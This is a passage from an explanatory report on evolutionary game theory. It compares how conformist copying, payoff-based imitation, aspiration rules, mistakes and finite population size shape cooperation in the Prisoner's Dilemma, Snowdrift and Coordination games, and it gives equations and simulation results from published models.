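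In the Snowdrift game, learning from payoffs keeps the group near ten shovellers for a long time. When chance eventually removes one strategy, everyone usually ends up waiting, because ten is closer to zero than to thirty. Conformist learning makes one strategy disappear sooner because it replaces some of the payoff-based learning that protects the rarer strategy, and because it favours the more common one. The strategy with more users at the start then tends to take over.

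These results assume that people copy what others do on a given occasion. Molleman and colleagues note that if drivers could instead copy a plan to shovel with probability 1/3, the whole population could adopt that plan, and conformism would be unlikely to change the proportion who shovel. They also doubt that people could easily tell which probability somebody else was using.

### When only some people conform

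The results so far assume that everyone uses the same combination of conformist and payoff-based learning. Molleman and colleagues suggest that the mix of cooperators and defectors in the Snowdrift game could survive if some people were conformists and others learned from payoffs.

Suppose 40 per cent of drivers always do what the majority of the population does, and the other 60 per cent copy drivers with higher payoffs. Once most drivers wait, all the conformists wait. The others take up shovelling until it has the same payoff as waiting, which happens when a third of all drivers, or five ninths of those who copy by payoff, shovel. This is the same mix as without conformists. If instead every driver followed the majority 40 per cent of the time, no mix would be stable.

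In this population conformists earn 5/3, the same as everyone else, although they never look at payoffs. Rozzi (2025) similarly concludes that following the majority may lead to the same results as being rational, even in anti-coordination games such as Snowdrift. If careful thought takes effort, conformists could have an evolutionary advantage. But they can also earn less than the others. If 60 per cent of drivers are conformists and most people shovel at the start, the conformists keep shovelling and earn 2.2 each, while the others all wait and earn 3.

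### Does conformism help cooperation spread between groups?

Most of the dispute over conformism concerns populations divided into many groups. Boyd, Richerson and others argue that conformism makes people within a group behave alike and keeps rare defectors from spreading in a cooperative group. Groups then differ more from one another, so competition between them has more effect. If cooperative groups grow faster, win conflicts or attract imitators, cooperation can spread even though defectors earn more within each group.

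Henrich and Boyd add punishment to this argument. In their model, people can give up some of their payoff to punish defectors, then to punish those who failed to punish, and so on through several levels. If nearly everyone cooperates and punishes, someone who cooperates but never punishes earns only slightly more than the others, because the only people to punish are the few who defected by mistake. Even weak conformism can outweigh this small advantage.

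With groups of 20, a 1 per cent rate of mistakes and punishment that lowers the target's payoff by three times as much as the punisher's, the formula implies that conformism needs to make up only about 0.33 per cent of learning. A second level of punishment lowers the requirement to about 0.07 per cent, because people then need to punish even less often. With enough levels, any amount of conformism is sufficient, as long as a group of this size makes fewer than one mistake on average at each stage.

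Once conformism holds the last level of punishment in place, people who fail to punish at the level below are themselves punished, so punishing gives the higher payoff there. The same holds at each lower level, down to cooperation itself. But if cooperating costs more than the punishment for defecting, conformism has to make up the difference. When punishment covers half the cost, conformism must account for more than a third of learning, compared with more than half when there is no punishment. Henrich and Boyd suggest this might explain why Americans pay more tax than the expected penalties would justify. They concede that universal defection without punishment is also stable, so cooperation must still spread from one group to others.

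Molleman and colleagues tested how cooperation spreads between groups without punishment. Their population has 1,000 people, divided equally into 10 to 200 groups, and starts with a single cooperator. People usually learn within their own group, by comparing payoffs or by conforming. Sometimes two people from different groups compare payoffs and one may copy the other, but this is so rare that each group becomes uniform again before the next such contact.

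Cooperation became more likely to take over the population as conformism replaced learning from payoffs. But conformism was not the reason. Less learning from payoffs means less pressure towards defection, whatever replaces it. Molleman and colleagues therefore ran the same model with unbiased copying in place of conformism, and cooperation did better in every case they examined. (The article gives two different values for the strength of conformism in this comparison, 1 and 5.)

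With the settings of their 30-person model, a lone cooperator in a group of defectors has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of converting the group if all learning follows payoffs. Replacing half of this learning with unbiased copying raises the chance to about 1 in 460. Replacing the same half with conformist learning lowers it to about 1 in 47,000, because both payoffs and the popularity of defection then push the cooperator to switch back. With conformism half as strong, the chance is better than under payoffs alone but still far below 1 in 460.

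The benchmark is strong evidence only about cooperation that starts with one person and has to spread through lone arrivals. Molleman, Quiñones and Weissing (2013) varied these conditions in *Cultural evolution of cooperation*, simulating 50 groups of 20 people who could contribute to a public good. Each contributor gives up 1 unit and the group shares 3 units equally, so the contributor gets back only 0.15. Within groups, people learned by combining payoff comparison with either the majority-of-three rule, unbiased copying or copying a fixed group leader.

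Groups influence each other in one of two ways. Under contagion, a person whose group does worse than another copies one member of the better-performing group. Under replacement, the whole group takes on the strategies of the better-performing group. Replacement happens correspondingly less often, so the expected number of people who change is the same in both cases.

| How groups influence each other | One group cooperates at the start | Nobody cooperates at the start |
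|---|---|---|
| Contagion | Conformism hinders cooperation | Conformism hinders cooperation |
| Replacement | Conformism can help | Conformism hinders cooperation |

Replacement brings in 20 cooperators at once, so conformism protects them from the start. This protection is strongest when conformism accounts for more than about 60 per cent of learning within groups and contact between groups is rare. Frequent contact brings in defectors faster than conformism can remove them. When everyone defects at first and cooperation arises only through occasional spontaneous switches, conformism suppresses these switches before any group becomes cooperative. Copying a leader helps cooperation in all four cases, because a leader who happens to cooperate can convert a whole group of defectors.

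Several of the models that support conformism assume both replacement and a cooperative group at the start. One is *When in Rome, do as the Romans do* (2007), in which conformism and imitation of those with higher payoffs evolve by natural selection, alongside cooperation and punishment. Henrich and Boyd's model also needs a group that already cooperates. It adds punishment, which gives cooperators the higher payoff within such a group, whereas defectors always have the higher payoff in the two models without punishment. The disagreement with Molleman and colleagues is therefore more about how the first cooperative group forms than about what conformism does. Conformism makes it harder for such a group to form but protects it once it exists.

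It is also doubtful that conformism keeps groups different. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* cites a model by Morgan and Thompson in which people, besides conforming, have biases towards particular behaviours. In this model, conformism could preserve differences between groups only if it was strong or people had no such biases. The thresholds in the Prisoner's Dilemma fit this finding, because learning from payoffs constantly biases people towards defection.

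### Conformists on a network

Simulations on networks, where people play only with their neighbours, are more favourable to conformism. Cooperators on a network can survive in clusters, whose members mostly meet one another. *Leaders should not be conformists in evolutionary social dilemmas* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2016) made a fraction of the players conformists, who tend to adopt the most common strategy among their neighbours. The rest copied neighbours with higher payoffs. In the main version, the payoff was 1 for mutual cooperation, 1.1 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise.

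Cooperation rose when enough randomly chosen people were conformists. Conformists smooth the borders between clusters of cooperators and defectors, which leaves defectors fewer places to invade. Where some people had many more neighbours than others, cooperation was highest when conformists were mainly people with few neighbours, because they followed the well-connected ones into large clusters. Cooperation was lower when the well-connected people conformed than when conformists were chosen at random.

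Some of the rise in cooperation occurs simply because conformists ignore payoffs. If everybody conforms, neither strategy has an advantage. Szolnoki and Perc acknowledge that this explains the gradual increase they saw even when the well-connected people conformed. Their populations also start with half the players cooperating, which favors cooperators much more than starting with one among 1,000 people.

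*Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026) also found that the effect of conformity depends on the shape of the network. It examined people who differ in how sensitive they are to conformity. Conformity raised cooperation on a ring where everyone has the same number of neighbours. On a scale-free network, where a few people have very many neighbours, it mostly lowered cooperation, because the well-connected people no longer guided the others. The population on the scale-free network could also end in either of two very different states.

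On the scale-free network, the effect of conformity also depended on how much the game multiplied contributions. Conformity favoured defection when the multiplier was 3 or more, and cooperation when it was 2 or less, where cooperation was hardest to sustain. It made little difference when people were only slightly sensitive to it. By contrast, the American Institute of Physics news article *Mixed update rules point to the dynamics of cooperation in simulated populations* (2025) reports simulations of a modified Prisoner's Dilemma in which even a small probability of conformist updating produced subgroups of cooperators.

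### When people can also copy how others learn

In most of these models, the researcher sets the number of conformists. Szolnoki and Chen (2018) let this number change in *Competition and partnership between conformity and payoff-based imitations in social dilemmas*. Each player on a square grid has a strategy, cooperation or defection, and a learning method, conformism or payoff comparison. All four combinations are equally common at the start. Players update their strategy using their own learning method. They can also separately copy a neighbour's learning method, and are more likely to do so if that neighbour has a higher payoff. The payoff is R = 1 for mutual cooperation and P = 0 for mutual defection, while T and S vary.

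In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the competition between learning methods made no notable difference. Cooperators of both kinds soon died out, and only defectors remained.

In the Snowdrift game, the outcome depended on T and S. When both were moderate, such as T = 1.4 and S = 0.4, conformist cooperators took over the whole grid. Conformism by itself favours neither strategy, but it creates uniform areas that earn different payoffs. Conformists in a cooperative area earn the full reward from every neighbour, so players who compare payoffs adopt their learning method. Conformists in an area of defectors earn nothing, so those players have no reason to copy them. When T or S was high, a neighbouring cooperator and defector together earned at least as much as two cooperators in a uniform area, and learning from payoffs took over instead. With a very low S and a high T, only defectors survived.

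In the stag hunt, cooperators who learned from payoffs and cooperators who copied the majority helped each other against defectors. At T = 0.89 and S = -0.3, a grid where everybody learns from payoffs ends with everyone defecting. Using the same values, Szolnoki and Chen put payoff learners on one half of a grid and conformists on the other. Defectors nearly took over the first half, and the conformists beside them began to defect as well. Then the two kinds of cooperators mixed and reversed the trend. Conformist cooperators, surrounded by others who cooperated, resisted the payoff-learning defectors. Payoff-learning cooperators broke up the regular borders that conformist defectors need to advance. The two kinds of defectors gained no comparable advantage from each other, and the whole grid ended up cooperating.

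## Judging one's own payoff against an aspiration

Under Premise 4, people compare the two strategies with each other. Under an aspiration rule, also known as win-stay, lose-shift, a person instead has a standard for what is good enough, keeps the current strategy if the latest payoff reaches it, and otherwise switches. For example, a driver who is content with getting home at a reasonable hour may do the same in the next storm without asking how the neighbours fared. This is individual rather than social learning, but it is included here because comparing its outcomes with those of copying shows what social comparison contributes.

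### One encounter and a fixed standard

Suppose everyone has a standard of 2.5 and judges only their latest game. In all three payoff tables, a person who met a cooperator earned at least 3, and a person who met a defector earned at most 2. People are therefore dissatisfied exactly when their partner defected. This has probability 1 - x for cooperators and defectors alike, so u and v both equal 1 - x, and

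dx/dt = (1 - x)(1 - x) - x(1 - x) = (1 - x)(1 - 2x)

All three games now have the same equation and the same stable state, with half the population cooperating. Whether a person switches depends on whether their partner cooperated, not on whether their own choice was a good one. Cooperators and defectors therefore switch at the same rate, so the larger group loses more people until the two are equal. Universal cooperation is also a rest point, because everyone is satisfied, but it is unstable. A lone defector earns 4 or 5 and keeps defecting, while the exploited partner switches to defection.

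At the half-and-half mix, the average payoff is 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2.25 in the Snowdrift game, compared with 1 and 5/3 when players copy those who earn more. In the Coordination game it is 2.75, between the two averages that copying can lead to, 2 and 5.

The result depends on the standard lying between the payoffs from meeting a defector and those from meeting a cooperator. Other standards give other outcomes:

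| Standard | Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperators | Snowdrift: shovellers | Coordination: deer hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3.5 | 38% | 38% | 50% |
| 4.5 | 50% | 38% | 100% |
| 5.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With a standard of 0.5, the only dissatisfied people in the Snowdrift game are drivers who waited and met another who did the same, so everyone eventually shovels. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only dissatisfied people are exploited cooperators, so cooperation disappears. With a standard of 4.5 in the Coordination game, only a shared deer is good enough, so hare hunters always switch and the whole population ends up hunting deer from any start. The share of cooperators settles at 38 per cent when only defectors who met a cooperator are satisfied. A standard above every payoff makes everyone switch each time they reconsider, so the share again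 settles at one half.

These outcomes also depend on people changing partners. If two people always play the Prisoner's Dilemma with each other and one defects by mistake, the exploited partner defects next. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperating. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) studied a gradual version for a fixed pair, with the payoffs used here and a standard of 2. Each player cooperates with some probability, and a satisfactory payoff makes them more likely to repeat the action that led to it.

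The players' probabilities of cooperating stay near 0.37 at first, but eventually both players settle on cooperation. With fast learning, this was almost certain to have happened after 512 rounds. When the players learned an eighth as fast, their probabilities were still near 0.37 after two million rounds. One mistake in a thousand choices was enough to break up cooperation occasionally.

### Degrees of dissatisfaction

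People who play many games can judge their average payoff instead of the latest one. Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players*, analysed this version for every game with two strategies. With a standard of 2.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors are satisfied when at least half the population cooperates, and cooperators when at least five sixths do. If fewer than five sixths cooperate at the start, the share of cooperators moves to one half. Otherwise everyone is satisfied and the share doesn't change. In the Coordination game, the share of deer hunters stays where it starts if it is at least half, and otherwise settles at 25 per cent.

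A graded rule removes the frozen states. The chance of switching is now

1/(1 + e^(β(payoff - standard)))

where β measures how sensitive people are to the difference. Someone who just meets the standard switches half the time, and the chance falls as the payoff rises but never reaches zero. When everybody defects, some defectors therefore switch to cooperating, and there are no cooperators to switch back. When everybody cooperates, the reverse happens. No uniform state can be a rest point, so every stable state is a mix. With β = 1, average payoffs and a standard of 2.5, the stable share of cooperators is about 42 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 46 per cent in the Snowdrift game and 41 per cent in the Coordination game.

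When β is large, escape from a formerly frozen state can take a very long time. In simulations of a Prisoner's Dilemma, Aguilar-Janita and colleagues found that the level of cooperation still depended on the starting share of cooperators after a time they consider comparable to the length of a laboratory experiment. Much later, cooperation fell to a lower level that was the same for every starting share. In some games, several mixes remain stable when β is large.

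When β is small, the aspiration level has little effect on the stable share of cooperators, because raising it makes cooperators and defectors equally more likely to switch. Lim and Wittek (2018), in *Satisfied-defect, unsatisfied-cooperate*, show that this share is about 1/2 + βD/8, where D is the payoff advantage of cooperating. At x = 1/2, D is -1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and -1/2 in Snowdrift and Coordination, so all three games settle slightly below one half.

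### Finite populations and larger groups

In a finite population, the share of cooperators keeps fluctuating, so we use its long-run average. *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2014) calculates when this average exceeds one half under the graded rule with small β, known as weak selection. For two players, the condition is R + S > T + P. None of the three running games meets it, as the sums are 3 against 5, 4 against 5, and 5 against 6. Imitation that depends weakly on payoffs favours cooperation under the same condition, so in two-player games under weak selection, comparing payoffs with others doesn't change which strategy is more common.

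In groups of more than two people, the condition for cooperation to be the more common strategy differs between the aspiration rule and imitation. Suppose that when k of a player's d - 1 partners cooperate, a cooperator earns a(k) and a defector earns b(k). Under the aspiration rule, each difference a(k) - b(k) is multiplied by the number of ways to choose k cooperators among the d - 1 partners, and cooperation is more common if the results have a positive sum. Under imitation, all the differences count equally.

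The weights differ because people who switch almost at random each cooperate about half the time, independently of one another, so evenly mixed groups are the most common. Copying makes people alike, so it produces lopsided groups much more often.

Du and colleagues apply this to a public good that requires a minimum number of contributors. Each of ten people has one unit and may contribute it. If enough do, the contributions are multiplied and divided among all ten; otherwise everyone ends up with nothing. When seven contributors are needed, the aspiration rule favours contributing if the multiplier exceeds 0.73, while imitation requires more than 3. When three are needed, the aspiration rule has the higher threshold, about 8.1 compared with 7 for imitation.

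In a Snowdrift game with five drivers who share the labour, aspiration favours shovelling only if getting home is worth at least 6.2 times the total labour cost, compared with 2.3 times under imitation.

Du and colleagues found numerically that their condition also predicted the more common strategy at larger β in the games they examined. But the condition can fail when people react strongly. In the Coordination game, people who judge single payoffs against a sharp standard of 4.5 all end up hunting deer, even though R + S is smaller than T + P.

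Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, found a more general limit on copying. Suppose four people play a public goods game together with a multiplier of 6. Each unit contributed returns 1.5 to the contributor, so everyone gains by contributing, whatever the others do. But a free rider gets an equal share of the pot without contributing, and so always earns more than the contributors. People who compare payoffs therefore tend to copy the free riders.

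Foster and colleagues prove that if every defector earns more than every cooperator and random switches favour neither strategy, standard copying rules keep the long-run average of cooperation at or below one half. The average can be higher under rules that compare a person's payoff with their own standard or with what their other action would have earned.

### Cooperating only when dissatisfied

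In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ordinary aspiration rule never raises cooperation above one half. Lim and Wittek looked for an alternative among all 16 rules that choose an action based on a person's current strategy and whether they are satisfied. They required that satisfied and dissatisfied people act differently, and that satisfied people defect, since defecting saves the cost of cooperating and their payoff would still meet their aspiration. The only rule that meets both requirements is to defect when satisfied and cooperate when dissatisfied.

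Under the graded version of this rule, more than half the population cooperates if the standard is high enough, which in the running Prisoner's Dilemma means above 2, the average payoff in a population split evenly between cooperators and defectors. With a standard of 2.5 and β = 1, about 58 per cent cooperate, compared with 42 per cent under the ordinary rule. At that standard, the share approaches two thirds as β grows. The share can come close to 100 per cent if the standard is above 3.5 and people react strongly.

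When everyone cooperates, each person earns 3, so with an aspiration above 3.5 cooperation lasts because everyone remains dissatisfied. The rule also implies that a higher cost of cooperating leads to more cooperation, because it makes people less satisfied. Lim and Wittek justify why a satisfied person would defect, but their only basis for claiming that a dissatisfied person cooperates is the requirement that the two act differently, even though cooperating always lowers a person's own payoff in this game.

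### Standards that adapt

A fixed standard is hard to defend if people keep missing it. In the half-and-half Prisoner's Dilemma, they average 2 but keep expecting 2.5. *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma* (Palomino and Vega-Redondo, 1999) lets a common standard follow a population statistic, such as the average payoff, while people meet new partners every round. The further people fall short of the standard, the more likely they are to switch strategies. If they are responsive enough, a constant share of the population keeps cooperating, but always less than half.

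A simple case shows why. Suppose the standard always equals the current average payoff, 1 + 2x, and the chance of switching is proportional to the shortfall. Only people who met a defector fall short. A cooperator among them earned 0 and misses the standard by 1 + 2x, while a defector earned 1 and misses it by 2x. The share of cooperators then changes in proportion to

x(1 - x)(1 - 4x)

and settles at 25 per cent. With the sharp rule, where the size of the shortfall doesn't matter, it would remain at one half.

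In the Coordination game, by contrast, adaptation creates a second stable outcome. The average payoff is 2 + 3x², which exceeds 4 when more than about 82 per cent of the population hunts deer. Under the sharp rule, hare hunting is then never good enough, and everyone ends up hunting deer. If the share of deer hunters starts lower, it still goes to one half.

Posch, Pichler and Sigmund (1998), in *The Efficiency of Adapting Aspiration Levels*, asked when adapting aspiration levels lead two-player repeated games to an efficient outcome. They concluded that in many social interactions, rules based only on one's own payoff are not enough. Posch (2001), in *Win Stay, Lose Shift or Imitation*, therefore let players base their aspiration level on someone else's latest payoff, a form of social comparison in which they see what the other person earned but not what that person did.

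If the other person is a random member of the population, the Prisoner's Dilemma again ends in universal defection and the Snowdrift game in an even mix, as under "imitate if better". In the Coordination game, any mix of the two actions is a rest point, whereas "imitate if better" leads to one of the two uniform states. Seeing the other person's action changes the outcome only in the Coordination game.

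If people instead compare themselves with the person they are about to play, both the shifting rule and the copying rule lead to universal cooperation in all three games in Posch's model. The reason is easiest to see with copying. Both partners use the strategy of whoever did better, so from then on all pairs match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperators earned 3 and mutual defectors 1, so when the two types meet, both cooperate. Defection continues only when two former defectors meet. If half the population defects, a quarter does in the next round and a sixteenth in the one after.

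Some cooperation also survives when some people always defect, as long as they make up less than half the population. Posch considers this kind of comparison more plausible because the people we deal with stand out to us more than strangers do.

### Imitators among people with their own standards

People can also combine individual and social learning. In Kroumi (2020), *Aspiration can promote cooperation in well-mixed populations as in regular graphs*, satisfied people tend to keep their strategy, while dissatisfied ones copy someone else, preferably someone with a high payoff. If cooperators and defectors have the same aspiration level on average, that level doesn't affect which strategy weak selection favours. Cooperation benefits when defectors are harder to satisfy. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone cooperator in a large population does better than chance only if defectors' aspiration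 level exceeds cooperators' by more than 3, which is three times the cost of cooperating.

Alternatively, some people may always imitate while others always rely on their own standard. Suppose the imitators use proportional imitation, compare average payoffs and can copy anyone in the population. The others follow the sharp rule with a standard of 2.5, so half of them cooperate whatever the imitators do. The population then settles as follows:

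| Share of imitators | Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperators | Snowdrift: shovellers | Coordination: deer hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 25% or 75% |
| 80% | 10% | 33% | 10% or 90% |
| 100% | 0% | 33% | 0% or 100% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all imitators defect, so each additional imitator lowers cooperation. In the Snowdrift game, additional imitators lower cooperation only until they make up a third of the population. Beyond that point, some imitators shovel, which offsets any surplus of waiting drivers and keeps the population at the Nash equilibrium. In the Coordination game, a second stable outcome appears once more than a third of the population imitates, because there are then enough imitators to carry the population past the tipping point of two thirds.

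In the Prisoner's Dilemma, some imitators who compare single payoffs cooperate if the population also includes people who judge their payoffs against an aspiration. There are always some cooperators among those people, and a defector who earned 1 may copy a cooperator who earned 3. When the two kinds of learner are equally common, about 12 per cent of the imitators and 31 per cent of the whole population cooperate.

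*Roles of mutation rate and co-existence of multiple strategy updating rules* (2019) also finds that people with aspirations support cooperation among imitators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but mixed populations usually cooperated less overall than the weighted average of the two pure populations. Imitators in that model could sustain cooperation on their own unless random changes of strategy were frequent, so mixing could reduce cooperation. When frequent random changes had destroyed cooperation among imitators, adding people with low aspirations raised cooperation above the weighted average.

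In the Prisoner's Dilemma, imitators always defect and earn 0.5 more than aspiration learners, who defect half the time. If people also copied the more successful way of learning, everyone would eventually imitate and defect, and the average payoff would fall from 2 to 1. In the Snowdrift game, the imitators' advantage disappears once they make up a third of the population, so the two ways of learning can coexist.

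## Mistakes, exploration and small populations

Premise 5 assumes that nobody switches strategy by mistake or to try something out, and that the population is so large that individual luck averages out. In a large population, mistakes alone mostly shift the stable states slightly, although frequent mistakes can destroy a stable state. In a small population, a strategy can take over completely by luck even when it earns less than the other strategy.

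### Occasional random switching

Suppose that one time in a hundred, a person who reconsiders switches strategy without looking at anything, and otherwise follows the best response rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every cooperator who reconsiders then switches, and so does 1 per cent of the defectors:

dx/dt = 0.01(1 - x) - x

The share of cooperators settles at 0.01/1.01, or about 1 per cent. If people use proportional imitation instead, the same mistakes keep the share at about 4 per cent, because copying removes cooperators more slowly.

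In the Snowdrift game, the mix stays at 33 per cent under best response and rises to about 35 per cent under proportional imitation. Random switching takes more people out of the larger group, so it pulls the share towards one half. It also removes the rest points at 0 and 1. If nobody shovels, a few people soon do so by mistake, and others copy them until the population reaches the mix.

The Coordination game is more fragile. Under best response, when 1 per cent of reconsiderations are mistakes, there are still two stable states, with about 1 and 99 per cent deer hunters. Under proportional imitation, the stable states are at about 3 and 94 per cent, and the tipping point rises from 67 to 70 per cent. If mistakes make up more than about 2.1 per cent of reconsiderations, the state with many deer hunters disappears. At 3 per cent, even a population that starts with only deer hunters ends up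 with 8 per cent deer hunters. Imitators are slow to correct mistakes in this state because a hare hunter among deer hunters earns 4 while the deer hunters earn 5, so a hare hunter who meets a deer hunter switches only a fifth of the time. Under best response, both stable states remain until mistakes make up half of all reconsiderations.

### When costly mistakes are rarer

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The logit rule captures this by letting the chance of choosing a strategy rise with its lead. A person who reconsiders chooses to cooperate with probability

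w(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-βD(x)))

where β again measures sensitivity to payoffs. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the rule approaches best response. The choice doesn't depend on the person's current strategy, so dx/dt = w(x) - x, as with the trials and samples earlier.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma D is always -1, so the share of cooperators settles at 1/(1 + e^β). The other two games need a numerical solution:

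| Sensitivity β | Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperators | Snowdrift: shovellers | Coordination: deer hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 43% | 20% |
| 3 | 5% | 39% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 2% | 38% | 0% or 98%, tipping point 77% |
| 5 | 1% | 37% | 0% or 99%, tipping point 73% |
| 10 | 0% | 35% | 0% or 100%, tipping point 69% |

The Coordination game has two stable states only when β exceeds about 3.1. If everybody starts by hunting deer, β is 3 and people reconsider in rounds, deer hunting leads by 1, so 95 per cent choose it in the next round. The few who chose hare reduce the lead to 0.86, so only 93 per cent choose deer in the following round, then 91 per cent, and the fall continues until hardly anyone does. When β is above 3.1, the lead is large enough to stop the fall at 88 per cent or higher. The state with few deer hunters survives at any β because the tipping point lies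 above one half, so even people who choose almost at random, and therefore split about evenly, are below it.

The same kind of error has no such effect when people copy. Under the Fermi rule, a person meets a random other and copies them with probability 1/(1 + e^(-β × lead)), so people sometimes copy those who earn less. Claussen (2008), in *Discrete stochastic processes, replicator and Fokker-Planck equations of coevolutionary dynamics*, gives the equation for a large population that compares average payoffs:

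dx/dt = x(1 - x) × tanh(βD(x)/2)

Because tanh has the same sign as its argument, the rest points and basins of attraction are those of the replicator equation, however small β is. Copying errors move people in both directions in proportion to how often cooperators and defectors meet, whereas errors in choosing a strategy bring back strategies that nobody else uses.

### The chance that one person's strategy takes over

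In a finite population, chance determines whether the number of cooperators rises or falls at each step. If people only copy one another, the population eventually reaches universal cooperation or universal defection and then stays there. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) derives the probability of each outcome for any process in which one person changes strategy at a time.

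Let φ_j be the chance that cooperation takes over when j of N people cooperate, so φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1. Let γ_j be the chance that the number of cooperators falls by one in the next step, divided by the chance that it rises by one. The present chance φ_j must equal the average of the chances after the next step, which gives

φ_(j+1) - φ_j = γ_j(φ_j - φ_(j-1))

Each additional cooperator therefore adds γ_j times as much to the chance as the previous one did. All these additions sum to 1, so a single cooperator takes over with probability

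φ_1 = 1/(1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + ... + γ_1γ_2···γ_(N-1))

If payoffs don't matter, every γ is 1 and the fixation probability is 1/N, which is the benchmark for the results below. Under the Fermi rule, γ_j = e^(-βD_j), where D_j is the payoff advantage of cooperating when j people cooperate.

D_j differs slightly from D(x) because nobody plays against themselves. A cooperator can meet one fewer cooperator than a defector can, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma lowers the cooperator's payoff advantage from -1 to -(N + 2)/(N - 1). With β = 0.1, a lone cooperator among ten people has about a 5 per cent chance of taking over, half the benchmark of 10 per cent. Among 100 people, the chance is about 1 in 275,000, against a benchmark of 1 in 100. Universal defection is therefore close to certain only when the population is large enough for the given strength of payoffs.

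### The Snowdrift mix in a finite population

In a small population, shovelling can disappear from the Snowdrift game because players don't play against themselves. In a group of five, a lone shoveller earns 1, while each of the other four meets the shoveller a quarter of the time and averages 5/4. Shovelling therefore earns less than waiting even when only one player shovels, and copying leads everyone to wait. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, by Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, describes the same effect for cooperation in general, since helping a partner in a very small population means helping a competitor.

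Best responders in the same group of five compare what they could earn from each action, instead of comparing their earnings with others'. When nobody shovels, shovelling earns 1 and waiting earns 0, so they start to shovel, and the group settles at two shovellers. Best response and copying lead to the same mix in a large population, but copying keeps a mix only in groups of more than six, with about N/3 - 1 shovellers in a group of N.

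Even then the mix is temporary. Payoffs push the number of shovellers back towards the mix from both sides, but a long enough run of unlikely steps can still remove the last shoveller, and under pure copying nobody takes up shovelling again. Traulsen and Hauert note that the average time until this happens grows exponentially with the population size and the intensity of selection. Under the Fermi rule with β = 1, a population that starts at the mix becomes uniform after each person has reconsidered this many times on average:

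| Population | Reconsiderations per person |
|---|---|
| 10 | 13 |
| 30 | 220 |
| 100 | about 10 million |

The group usually ends up with everyone waiting, as in Molleman and colleagues' group of thirty. This is partly because waiting has a larger advantage when nearly everyone shovels than shovelling has when nearly everyone waits. With ten drivers, three of whom shovel at first, everyone ends up shovelling in only about 1 case in 1,500.

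Rare mistakes restore the mix of strategies, since a single person who shovels by mistake can start it again. Claussen calculated the long-run distribution for a Moran process with rare mutations in a simple game related to Snowdrift, where two people earn 1 each if they act differently and nothing if they act alike. In a population of N people, the number using one strategy has the same distribution as the number of heads in N fair coin tosses. Among 100 people, it is between 40 and 60 about 96 per cent of the time.

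### The one-third rule

In the Coordination game, an infinite population of hare hunters can't reach universal deer hunting from a single deer hunter, but a finite population can. If payoffs had no effect, the chance of this in a population of N would be 1/N. Nowak and colleagues found in 2004 that, when selection is weak (payoffs have little effect on who reproduces or gets copied) and the population is large but finite, the chance exceeds 1/N exactly when the tipping point is below 1/3.

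The formula for φ_1 shows where the third comes from. When β is small, the product γ_1γ_2···γ_k is approximately 1 - β(D_1 + D_2 + ... + D_k). D_1 appears in all N - 1 products, D_2 in N - 2 of them, and D_(N-1) in only one. The lone cooperator therefore beats the benchmark if

(N - 1)D_1 + (N - 2)D_2 + ... + D_(N-1) > 0

Early steps count more than late ones. In a large population, the weight on D(x) is proportional to 1 - x, and the average value of x under these weights is 1/3. Because D is a straight line, its weighted average is D(1/3), so the condition reduces to D(1/3) > 0, or R + 2S > T + 2P. *Finite populations with frequency-dependent selection* (2012) expresses the same condition as a requirement that a strategy have above-average fitness when a third of the population uses it.

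A lone deer hunter fails this test. The tipping point is at 2/3, D(1/3) is -1, and R + 2S = 5 is less than T + 2P = 8. With 100 people and β = 0.01 under the Fermi rule, the deer hunter takes over with a probability of 0.59 per cent, below the benchmark of 1 per cent. A lone hare hunter among deer hunters is exactly on the borderline, because the tipping point for hare hunting is at a third of the population, and takes over with a probability of 1.00 per cent.

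The exact condition for a finite population breaks the tie in favour of hare hunting, though the difference matters less as the population grows. Nowak and colleagues call a strategy evolutionarily stable in a finite population of N if a lone user of the other strategy earns less and has less than a 1/N chance of taking over. Under this definition, hare hunting is stable at every population size and deer hunting is never stable, although both are stable in a large population that follows the replicator equation.

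Nowak and colleagues developed the one-third rule to explain how reciprocity might start. When two people repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat and permanent defection form a coordination game. With this report's example payoffs and an average of n rounds, the tipping point is a tit-for-tat share of 1/(2n - 2), which is below 1/3 when n is more than 2.5. A single tit-for-tat player can then be more likely to take over a large population of defectors than it would be by chance alone. Tit-for-tat does best in populations of intermediate size. In a small population, helping a competitor is too great a disadvantage, and in a large one, tit-for-tat has to survive too long while it is still rare.

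The one-third rule depends on selection being weak relative to population size. At any fixed selection intensity, the chance that a lone invader replaces a strategy that is the only best reply to itself goes to zero as the population grows. The rule is robust under weak selection, and *Universality of weak selection* (2010) describes derivations for several copying and reproduction processes, as well as exceptions. The rule also assumes a constant population size. In the simulations of growing populations in *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016), stronger selection could help a lone invader even when the tipping point was at or above a third.

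### Which state lasts longer when mistakes are rare

With rare mistakes, no takeover is final. The population spends nearly all its time at universal cooperation or universal defection if mistakes are rare enough, and now and then moves from one to the other. The time it spends in each depends on how the chance that a lone defector takes over compares with the chance that a lone cooperator does. Traulsen and Hauert show that the first divided by the second is the product of all the γs. Under the Fermi rule, this is

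e^(-β(D_1 + D_2 + ... + D_(N-1)))

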